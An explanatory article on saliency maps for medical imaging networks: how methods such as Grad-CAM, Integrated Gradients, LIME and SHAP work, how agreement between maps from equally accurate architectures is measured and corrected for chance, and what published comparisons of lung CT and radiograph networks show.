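# When equally accurate medical imaging networks highlight different regions: saliency maps and the choice of network

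## Image classifiers, test scores and saliency maps

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that learns to classify images from labelled examples. Researchers train CNNs on medical scans, such as radiographs and retinal photographs, to estimate how likely a patient is to have a given disease. A saliency map is a heatmap of a scan in which each part has a score for its importance to the network's output. Two CNNs trained on the same scans can diagnose test patients about equally well but have saliency maps that highlight different regions. How to interpret this difference depends on what the test scores and the saliency maps measure.

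### From scan to probability

A scan enters a CNN as a grid of brightness values. The first layer slides a set of filters, each a small grid of numbers called weights, over the scan. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. This produces one new grid per filter, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. A rectifier, or ReLU, then sets negative values to zero, and in some layers a pooling step shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer does the same to the feature maps. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) traced which patterns activate the filters of a trained CNN and found corners and edges in the second layer and entire objects, such as dogs and keyboards, in the fifth.

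The final layers combine the last feature maps into one number per class, the class score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a score of 2 for "glaucoma" and 0 for "healthy", the glaucoma probability is 0.88. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly compares the output with the correct label, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Medical developers can save effort by starting from a network already trained on everyday photographs. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, took four such networks, replaced their last layers with new ones ending in two outputs, glaucoma and healthy,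 and continued the training on photographs of the retina.

A network's architecture is the layout of its layers, and a few published architectures recur throughout medical imaging. The simplest is VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has up to 19 layers and uses 3×3 filters almost throughout. Three such layers in a row cover a 7×7 patch of the image with 27C² weights, where C is the number of feature maps, while a single layer of 7×7 filters would need 49C². In the 16-layer version, most of the 138 million weights are in three very large layers at the end, where every output depends on every input.

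Adding layers to a plain network eventually makes it less accurate, even on the images it was trained on. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20. The paper's ResNet adds shortcuts so that a block of layers with input x outputs F(x) + x and has to learn only the change F(x). On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, shortcuts cut the error of a 34-layer network from 28.5% to 25.0%.

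DenseNet, introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), extends the shortcuts so that each layer receives the feature maps of all the layers before it. A network with L layers therefore has L(L+1)/2 connections (15 instead of 5 when L is 5). Because later layers can reuse earlier feature maps, the network needs far fewer weights.

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced Inception, which runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side. Because 5×5 filters require a lot of computation, extra 1×1 filters first reduce the number of feature maps. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) replaces the 5×5 filters with successive layers of smaller ones. Training, rather than any of these layouts, determines which features of a scan affect the output.

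### Accuracy, AUC and individual patients

Accuracy is the share of patients a classifier labels correctly. It can change with the threshold, commonly 0.5, used to convert the classifier's probabilities into labels. Accuracy also makes classifiers for rare diseases look better than they are. If 5% of patients are ill, a program that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids both problems. It is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Suppose two diseased patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients have scores of 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four diseased–healthy pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75, while the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 50%.

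Both numbers summarise a whole group of patients without showing which ones the classifier got wrong. Take two classifiers that are each right on 90 of 100 patients. With only two possible labels, they disagree about a patient exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If they share k mistakes, they disagree on 20 − 2k patients, which can be anywhere from 0 to 20. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect k to be about 1, giving about 18 disagreements. Similarly, the AUC in the four-patient example would be 0.75 whichever of the four pairs was in the wrong order. Disagreement between similarly accurate models about individual patients is called predictive multiplicity.

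### What each saliency method computes

The simplest saliency method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the input image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A CNN is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the slopes of that function are the gradients. The map's value at each pixel is the absolute value of ∂S/∂I, where S is the class score and I is the pixel's brightness. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Sigut and colleagues stress that this measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributed to the output.

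Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a small example of the difference. Let the output be f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason that the output is not 0. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, fades in the real image x along a straight line, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

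IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, the entire change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. But because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline even if its blackness affected the output. This is a problem for radiographs, where the finding can be a dark area, such as the air around a collapsed lung. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that no other path between baseline and image always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

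Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its feature maps still preserve position while responding to whole parts of objects. For each feature map Aₖ, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score y over all Z positions in the map, which gives that map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

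It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

A blank area on a Grad-CAM map can mean that the region hardly mattered or that it counted against the class. The map is also coarse, with 14×14 cells for VGG and 7×7 for the last feature maps of a ResNet. In an image 224 pixels wide, each ResNet cell covers 32×32 pixels. Software then enlarges and smooths the map to the size of the image. Two architectures can therefore produce maps of different resolution even if they learned the same things.

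Occlusion does not require gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" with a ball still in view. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel changed the output more than covering the lettering did. The user chooses the size and colour of the square. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that in any test that alters pixels, the score may drop simply because the altered picture resembles nothing in the training data.

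*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME greys out random subsets of them, records the network's output for each altered picture, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. The fit minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between g and the network f, π gives more weight to pictures close to the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g become the map. The paper also describes a limit of this method. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can show why. The same would apply to a network that relied on the overall exposure of a radiograph.

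SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Reveal the superpixels one at a time and credit each with the change in output when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, average over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here M is the number of superpixels, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out superpixel i, and f(S) is the network's expected output when only the superpixels in S are known. The values add up to the difference between the network's output for this image and its average output. Because M superpixels have 2ᴹ subsets, software usually estimates the sum from a sample of these subsets. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once one has decided how to represent a missing superpixel, no other additive method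 has three properties they consider desirable. They also proved that LIME gives the same values only with one choice of weighting.

Even methods backed by proofs can divide the credit differently for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path between them, x₁ is the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The game-theoretic rule changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever input changes second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

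A saliency map shows computed scores, though people often say that the network "looks at" whatever the map highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues also write of where the model "has to look". Unlike a radiologist, who can skip a corner of a film, a CNN applies its filters to the whole image, so the regions that stay dark on the map also enter the calculation. The map's faithfulness is how well its scores reflect what the output depends on, and none of the formulas above guarantees it.

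### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. As Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recounts, Breiman had noticed that many different equations often fit the same data with about the same minimum error. The Rashomon set is the collection of all such models:

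R(ε) = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ Lₘᵢₙ + ε}

F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, Lₘᵢₙ is the lowest error in the class and ε is a small tolerance. If the best network is wrong on 10% of patients and ε is one percentage point, every network in F with an error of 11% or less belongs to the set. For a comparison of a ResNet with a DenseNet, F has to contain both, but much of the literature defines it more narrowly. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) prefer a looser test, in which two models belong together if they are close on every performance measure the developer has chosen.

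Image classifiers can have large Rashomon sets, even for everyday objects. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 small ResNets that differed only in the random elements of training, and the accuracies within each pool were very close. Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the labels and suspects that the effect is weaker in computer vision, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Labels are less certain in diagnosis. For example, Sigut and colleagues point out that doctors usually diagnose glaucoma from the patient's history and several tests together, so a photograph of the retina may not be enough to determine the label.

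They separate three things that can differ inside a Rashomon set: how many good models there are, what those models predict for individual cases, and which evidence they use. For the predictions they measure ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two models in the set give different labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the networks were about 86% accurate and ambiguity reached roughly 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, which consists of pictures of clothing, accuracy was about 93% and ambiguity typically stayed below 20%. (Ambiguity can exceed the limit for a single pair of classifiers because a case counts as soon as any two networks in the set disagree.)

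A large Rashomon set, meaning a set of models with nearly equal accuracy, does not imply much disagreement among its members. On tabular data, networks that differed only in their random starting weights tended to form smaller Rashomon sets than networks that differed only in the order of the training examples, yet they disagreed more about individual cases. Two networks can also give a patient the same label while their saliency maps highlight different features. Test scores don't capture this difference because they measure only the labels. Apicella and colleagues study it by measuring map agreement, the similarity of two saliency maps of the same image, and warn that low agreement does not prove that the networks use different causal mechanisms.

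### Two networks with the same score

Suppose a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 both reach an AUC of 0.90 on the same chest radiographs. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, the ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map highlights the lower right lung, while the DenseNet-121's highlights a shoulder. Should that count against the DenseNet-121?

Early papers on saliency methods suggest that saliency maps should influence the choice of network, but their results don't quite fit the two chest radiograph networks. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explanations as an aid to choosing between models. Their best-known case is a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism group. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing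 to do with atheism, but a highlighted patch over a shoulder could reflect bone, brightness or a marker that the hospital put on the film. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same prediction. However, one network in that experiment was more accurate than the other, whereas the two radiograph networks are equally accurate.

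Developers face this question when they decide which of several trained networks to release. Ganesh and colleagues observe that developers often choose an architecture because it is popular and a random seed arbitrarily, so a product's saliency maps may depend partly on habit and chance. Hospital purchasers face the question when two vendors quote similar AUCs but show different heatmaps. The question is harder for clinicians to notice. Ganesh and colleagues worry that conflicting maps could confuse clinicians during a diagnosis, but a clinician whose hospital bought one network will see only one map, with no sign that an equally accurate network would have highlighted another part of the scan.

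## How the agreement between two saliency maps is measured

Many pairs of saliency maps partly overlap, and judging their agreement by eye is unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. The outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map even after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Researchers therefore calculate agreement with a formula, but whether two networks seem to agree can depend on the formula they choose.

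The two maps below are small enough to check by hand. Each has 16 cells and a highest value of 1. Map A peaks in the top left corner, map B peaks at the right end of the third row, and both are zero along the bottom.

| Row | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 1.0 |
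| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

### Overlap of the highlighted regions

Intersection over union (IoU) requires a threshold that turns each map into a mask, the set of cells that count as highlighted. It is the number of cells in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

With a threshold of 0.2, both masks consist of the upper 12 cells, so the IoU is 12/12 = 1. With a threshold of 0.75, each mask has three cells, none of them shared, so the IoU is 0/6 = 0. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, used the 0.2 threshold for chest radiographs, and Sigut and colleagues used 0.75 of the map's maximum for retinal photographs. IoU does not depend on how bright a cell is once it passes the threshold, or on how far apart two separate regions are.

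The Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), divides the shared area by the average size of the two masks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that it equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures give the same ranking for single images, but their averages over patients can give different rankings. Suppose the maps from networks P and Q have an IoU of 0 for one patient and 1 for another, while the maps from networks R and S have an IoU of 0.45 for both patients. P and Q have the higher mean IoU (0.50 against 0.45) but the lower mean Dice coefficient (0.50 against 0.62).

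Top-k overlap fixes the size of the masks instead of the brightness. It is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common:

S = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Apicella and colleagues set k between 5% and 25% of the pixels. For maps A and B with k = 3, the overlap is 0. S equals the Dice coefficient because the masks are the same size. The drawback is that every map gets a highlighted region of the same size, even if one network's output depends on a small nodule and the other's on a whole lung.

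### Correlation and structural similarity

Pearson correlation needs no threshold. With ā and b̄ as the mean values of the two maps, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if one map is a brighter or higher-contrast copy of the other, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the bright areas of one tend to be dark in the other. For maps A and B, r is 0.26, but it drops to −0.32 without the empty bottom row, so all of the agreement comes from that row. The black border of a radiograph can raise a correlation in the same way. Pearson correlation also compares each cell only with the same cell in the other map, so a hot spot that has moved by its own width counts as a complete mismatch.

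Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies the same formula. This removes the influence of a few very high scores, but it gives more weight to the order of the low ones. Maps A and B have a Spearman correlation of 0.60, mainly because the same row is dark in both.

For saliency methods that produce negative scores, such as Integrated Gradients, the result also depends on whether the researcher keeps the sign. In the experiment with random weights, Adebayo and colleagues compared the original and new maps using Spearman correlation. The new maps still resembled the bird, and the correlation of absolute values reflected this, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the outline of the image can remain even when the scores inside it have changed sign.

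The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It combines the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σ_ab of the two maps:

SSIM = (2μ_aμ_b + C₁)(2σ_ab + C₂) / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. Software often calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results. For whole maps with equal means and variances, such as A and B, the formula reduces to the Pearson correlation, apart from the constants. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) used both measures to compare the saliency maps of five networks with those of copies whose weights they had rounded to 8 or 4 bits. In all 30 comparisons, the mean SSIM was no higher than the mean correlation and less than 0.08 below it, so it added little information.

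*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows mathematically that uncorrelated noise is enough to produce very low SSIM values. SSIM can therefore be low because the maps are noisy rather than because they highlight different regions.

Studies that compare saliency maps with human gaze often divide each map by its sum, which turns it into a probability distribution. One measure in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) is histogram intersection, which takes the smaller of the two maps' values in each cell and adds them up. Maps A and B have a histogram intersection of 0.68. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. Because a probability can't be negative, that study keeps only the parts of a map that support the class.

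Maps A and B therefore agree completely, partly or not at all, depending on the measure. Measures can also disagree on real scans. Elangovan and Ting compared maps from an early and a late stage of training for each of three networks, using LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights every position separately. Inception had the highest IoU (0.78), followed by DenseNet (0.70) and ResNet (0.52), but the order was reversed for Pearson correlation (0.22, 0.37 and 0.40). In *Attention Alignment*, however, the measures gave mostly the same ranking of four models. To find out whether the choice of measure matters for a given set of maps, one has to calculate more than one.

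### Position and anatomy

Elangovan and Ting also measured how far the centre of mass moves. The centre of mass c is the average position of all cells, weighted by their scores, and the displacement is a fraction of the image's diagonal:

D = ‖c(A) − c(B)‖ / √(h² + w²)

Here h and w are the height and width of the image. Unlike IoU and correlation, D distinguishes regions that narrowly miss each other from regions that are far apart. But it reduces each map to its centre of mass, so a map that highlights both lungs can have the same centre as a map that highlights only the heart. Faint scores also pull the centre towards the middle of the image. For maps A and B, D is only 0.16, although their brightest cells are 0.64 of a diagonal apart. Elangovan and Ting interpret displacements of about 0.1 as a sign that a network still relies on the same anatomical location, but a small D can't establish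 this.

A score by anatomical sector uses regions that have a meaning for doctors. Sigut and colleagues divided each photograph into six sectors of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and a seventh region for the background. The score of a sector is the share of the highlighted pixels that fall inside it:

score(sector) = |sector ∩ mask| / |mask|

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between two networks over all seven regions in all 148 test photographs (1,036 pairs of values). Small shifts within a sector no longer matter, but two maps can highlight opposite edges of the background and still have identical scores. Pooling the photographs is also a problem because two networks that highlight the background in nearly every eye will correlate strongly, even if their maps do not vary together from patient to patient.

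### Watson and colleagues' consistency score

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, considered cosine similarity and root mean squared error too insensitive to small but important differences between maps. Instead, they train a classifier to tell which of two networks a map came from. They compute maps of the same test images with both networks, feed the pixel scores to a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and record its accuracy, M. The consistency score is

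C = 1 − (1/α) Σ 2|M − 0.5|

where the sum runs over all α pairs of networks. If the classifier can only guess, M is 0.5 and C is 1. If it is always right, M is 1 and C is 0. An accuracy of 0.975 gives 2 × 0.475 = 0.95, so C is 0.05.

C depends on how easily a classifier can tell the two networks' maps apart, not on how much the maps overlap. Suppose two networks produce identical maps except for one corner pixel, which is always slightly brighter in the second network's maps. The classifier can identify every map from this pixel, so C is 0, although the IoU and the correlation are almost 1. C can also be 1 when the maps never overlap. Suppose one network highlights the left lung in a random half of the patients and the right lung in the rest, while the other network always highlights the opposite lung. The two collections of maps look alike, so the classifier can only guess. The consistency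 of about 0.33 that Watson and colleagues report for chest radiographs therefore does not mean that the maps overlapped by a third.

Watson and colleagues describe M as the average training accuracy in tenfold cross-validation. Accuracy on maps the classifier has not seen is safer, because when each map has more pixels than there are maps, a linear classifier can almost always separate its own training examples, even if the two networks' maps do not differ systematically.

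### Agreement by chance

Two unrelated maps will usually overlap somewhere. Suppose that each mask covers a fraction p of the image and that their positions are independent. A pixel then lies in both masks with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². Dividing the first by the second gives

expected IoU ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The IoU expected by chance is 0.11 for two masks that each cover 20% of the image, 0.33 for 50% and 0.54 for 70%. Lowering the threshold enlarges the masks and so increases the IoU of even unrelated maps. For top-k overlap, the chance level equals the fraction of the image selected, which is 0.05 to 0.25 for the values of k that Apicella and colleagues used.

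The formula is accurate for scattered pixels but too low for compact regions, which tend to overlap a lot or not at all. If two regions that each cover 20% of the image coincide exactly one time in five and otherwise do not overlap, their average IoU is 0.20, while the formula gives 0.11. For independent masks that each cover a fraction p of the image, the average always lies between p/(2 − p) and p.

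The chance level is even higher for medical images because the organ is usually in the middle. If both masks always fall in the central half of the image, a mask that covers 20% of the image covers 40% of that half. The chance level is then 0.4/1.6 = 0.25.

A simple correction puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. With s as the observed overlap and π as its chance level, it is

adjusted overlap = (s − π) / (1 − π)

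*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) applies this correction to importance scores for DNA sequences. It treats results of about −0.04 as no different from chance, rather than as evidence that the scores avoid the target. For top-k overlap, the correction is identical to Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes as one of the two most widely accepted ways to compare lists of selected features. For two lists of k features, drawn from t features and sharing o of them, the index is (o·t − k²) / (k(t − k)). *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features and found that omitting the correction had a large effect.

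The correction lowers some published agreement scores. Rabbi and colleagues found a top-20% IoU of 0.14 between the LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0 and those of its 8-bit copy. That is equivalent to a top-k overlap of 0.25, or 0.06 after correction, so the maps agreed barely more than two random maps would. Elangovan and Ting reported an IoU of 0.78 but not the size of their masks, which the correction depends on. The corrected value would be 0.75 if the masks covered 20% of the radiograph and 0.52 if they covered 70%.

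### What to compare the number with

Agreement above chance is easy to reach, so to find out whether the architecture causes a disagreement, we also need a retraining baseline. This is the map agreement between networks of the same architecture that differ only in their training run. Suppose a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 have a top-k overlap of 0.40. If two training runs of the ResNet-50 also have an overlap of about 0.40, and so do two of the DenseNet-121, changing the architecture made no measurable difference. If the overlap between training runs is 0.80 for both networks, changing the architecture made a large difference.

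Studies differ in how well they can estimate this baseline. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained Inception twice for each task, which gives only one pair of networks per task and no way to measure how much such pairs vary. Sigut and colleagues trained each architecture five times but on different subsets of the photographs, so their comparison also includes the effect of the data. Apicella and colleagues trained networks in pools of 100, and each pool contains 4,950 pairs. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, found LIME correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 between three architectures trained on lung scans. They report no retraining baseline, so the differences between the maps may not be due to the architectures.

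Comparing a trained network's maps with those of an untrained network, whose weights are random, shows how much agreement arises without learning. The maps can resemble each other because both depend on the same image and architecture. In Sigut and colleagues' sector scores, correlations between trained and untrained networks reached about 0.25, positive or negative, and they used this value as a rough boundary between low and high correlations. They also retrained networks after changing the labels of half the training images. For some architectures, two saliency methods still produced maps that correlated at around 0.5 or more with the original networks' maps, so the researchers dropped both methods.

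Comparing maps of different patients shows whether a network highlights much the same region in everyone. Arun and colleagues took 50 random pairs of maps from one network and used their average SSIM as a threshold. They reasoned that randomising a network should change its map of an image at least as much as switching to a completely different image does. The same comparison works for two trained networks. If the ResNet-50's map of one patient is as similar to the DenseNet-121's map of another patient as it is to the DenseNet-121's map of the same patient, the agreement does not depend on the individual scan.

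An average map serves a similar purpose. One can average a network's maps over many patients and compare the result with the other network's map of each new patient. If the average matches those maps as well as the first network's individual maps do, centre bias may explain the agreement. Arun and colleagues used an average of expert markings in this way when they tested localisation, and it did as well as or better than most saliency methods.

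For the comparison between networks, however, Arun and colleagues set the lower threshold at an SSIM of 0.5 because it is halfway between 0 and 1. This value is arbitrary, since smooth maps of unrelated images could exceed it, and noisy maps could fall below it even if the networks relied on the same features.

### Choices that change the result

Differences in map resolution between architectures can affect the IoU. For the 224×224-pixel radiographs that Elangovan and Ting used, Inception's maps have 5×5 cells, compared with 7×7 for ResNet and DenseNet. A single bright cell covers 1/25 of the image instead of 1/49, so Inception's masks can be larger and its IoU higher. Enlarging the maps hides this difference. Sigut and colleagues showed their Grad-CAM maps at the original resolution to avoid such distortions. To compare two maps, one can average both onto the same coarse grid. Enlarging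 a 7×7 map also turns 49 values into 50,176 pixels, and almost any correlation will be significant in a test that treats those pixels as independent.

Before applying a threshold, researchers commonly rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. A single extreme score can then push the other scores close to 0. If a map's lowest score is 0, a hospital's marker scores 5 and a lesion scores 0.9, the lesion is rescaled to 0.18, and a mask with a threshold of 0.2 excludes it. In a nearly blank map, rescaling stretches faint noise over the full range. Rescaling does not affect correlations or top-k overlap, but it can change SSIM and the IoU at a fixed threshold.

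Each map is also computed for a particular class. If one network predicts pneumonia and the other predicts a healthy lung, maps of their predicted classes show evidence for opposite conclusions. Sigut and colleagues used the predicted class whether or not it was correct, while Apicella and colleagues compared only pairs of networks that predicted the same class. Computing both maps for the disease class ensures that they show evidence for the same class in every patient.

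LIME's random sampling adds noise, so two runs on the same network can produce different maps. If this noise is independent between runs, the correlation we observe is roughly

r(observed) ≈ r(true) × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between repeated runs on each network. With ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 0.5, even two networks with the same underlying map would have a correlation of only 0.5, and an observed value of 0.25 would correspond to a true one of 0.5. Poudel and Veksler used 1,000 altered images per map and the same superpixels for all networks, but they do not report repeated runs. They also write that they stored the maps "using explanation segments as superpixel IDs". It is unclear whether they correlated LIME's importance scores or included the ID numbers, which are arbitrary labels.

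An average over all patients can hide a small group with very different maps. Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at images that the original network classified correctly but its rounded copy misclassified. The mean Grad-CAM correlations for these images were between −0.63 and −0.05, compared with 0.59 to 0.98 for all images. If they computed each map for the class its own network predicted, the two maps for each of these images were for different classes, which could explain part of the gap. Elangovan and Ting avoided this problem by keeping only the 2,430 of 3,354 radiographs that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. Their results therefore leave out the harder cases, for which a doctor might most want a map.

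The measured agreement also depends on how the scores are weighted. Elangovan and Ting averaged the IoU within each disease and then gave rare diseases more weight, so tuberculosis received 53% of the total weight with 4% of the test images. With this weighting, Inception's LayerCAM maps scored 0.08 higher for stability than DenseNet's. When every radiograph was weighted equally, the difference was 0.02.

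### A minimum report

A study that compares the saliency maps of two architectures should report at least the following:

1. The accuracy and AUC of every network, with five or more training runs per architecture on the same images. Five runs of each provide 20 pairs with the same architecture and 25 with different ones.
2. The saliency method, layer and target class, plus results from a second saliency method. Elangovan and Ting recommend two methods with different mathematical foundations. Methods that rely on random sampling also need the agreement between repeated runs on one network.
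3. The grid on which the comparison takes place, the scaling, and the treatment of negative scores and empty borders.
4. Top-k overlap for at least two values of k, with the chance level, and one correlation. Any IoU at a brightness threshold needs the average size of the masks beside it.
5. The same measures for retrained networks, an untrained network, maps of different patients and an average map.
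6. Separate results for patients whom both networks classify correctly, patients whom both get wrong, and patients on whom they disagree, with the number of patients and the spread in each group.
7. A confidence interval that reflects the choice of both patients and training runs. The 45 pairs in item 1 come from only ten networks, so they are not 45 independent observations.

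## Comparisons of architectures trained on the same medical images

Published comparisons of architectures meet only some of these requirements. Few have both nearly equal test scores and a retraining baseline.

### Lung CT networks with an AUC of 0.99

Poudel and Veksler trained three networks to classify chest CT slices as cancer or non-cancer. The first was their own CNN, which has six convolutional layers and was trained only on the CT images. The second was a ResNet-50 that kept its ImageNet weights, and they trained only the new layers at its end on CT. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches (256 here) and describes each patch with a list of numbers. Each of its eight layers updates every patch's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers from all patches, so distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer.

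The ResNet-50, the CNN and the transformer all had an AUC of 0.99, with accuracies of 98.61%, 97.91% and 93.75% respectively. The predicted probabilities of every pair of networks correlated at about 0.99 or more, but the LIME maps correlated at 0.25 for the CNN and the ResNet-50, 0.24 for the ResNet-50 and the transformer, and 0.22 for the CNN and the transformer. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach nearly the same predictions through "fundamentally different visual reasoning processes".

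The contrast between the correlations of 0.99 for predictions and 0.25 for maps is less dramatic than it seems because they measure different things. The first is calculated across images. If nearly every image gets a probability close to 0 or 1, any two networks that separate the classes well will have highly correlated predictions, whatever they rely on. The second is calculated across the parts of an image, which do not fall into two such clear groups. We should therefore expect a gap even between two training runs of one architecture. But Poudel and Veksler understate the disagreement when they write that the networks shared less than 0.26 of their "explanatory signal", because the share of variance that two maps have in common is r², which is only 5% to 6% here.

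Poudel and Veksler set aside 10% of 1,190 images for testing, which is 119 images, but no whole number of correct answers out of 119 gives the transformer's accuracy of 93.75%. The smallest test set that fits all three accuracies has 144 images. On a set of that size, the ResNet-50 would have classified 142 images correctly, the CNN 141 and the transformer 135. The ResNet-50 would then have made one fewer error than the CNN and seven fewer than the transformer, so it and the transformer must have disagreed about at least seven images.

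The networks can disagree like this and still have a correlation of 0.99 only if their probabilities for the disputed images were close to the threshold. For two sets of probabilities with the same mean and the same variance σ², the mean squared difference is 2σ²(1 − r). The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so with r = 0.99 the squared differences over 144 images add up to at most 0.72. If that total is split evenly among seven disputed images, the two networks differ by about 0.3 on each of them (for example, 0.35 against 0.65) and agree exactly on the other 137. The transformer's lower accuracy may therefore come from cases close to the threshold, which would explain why its AUC is just as high.

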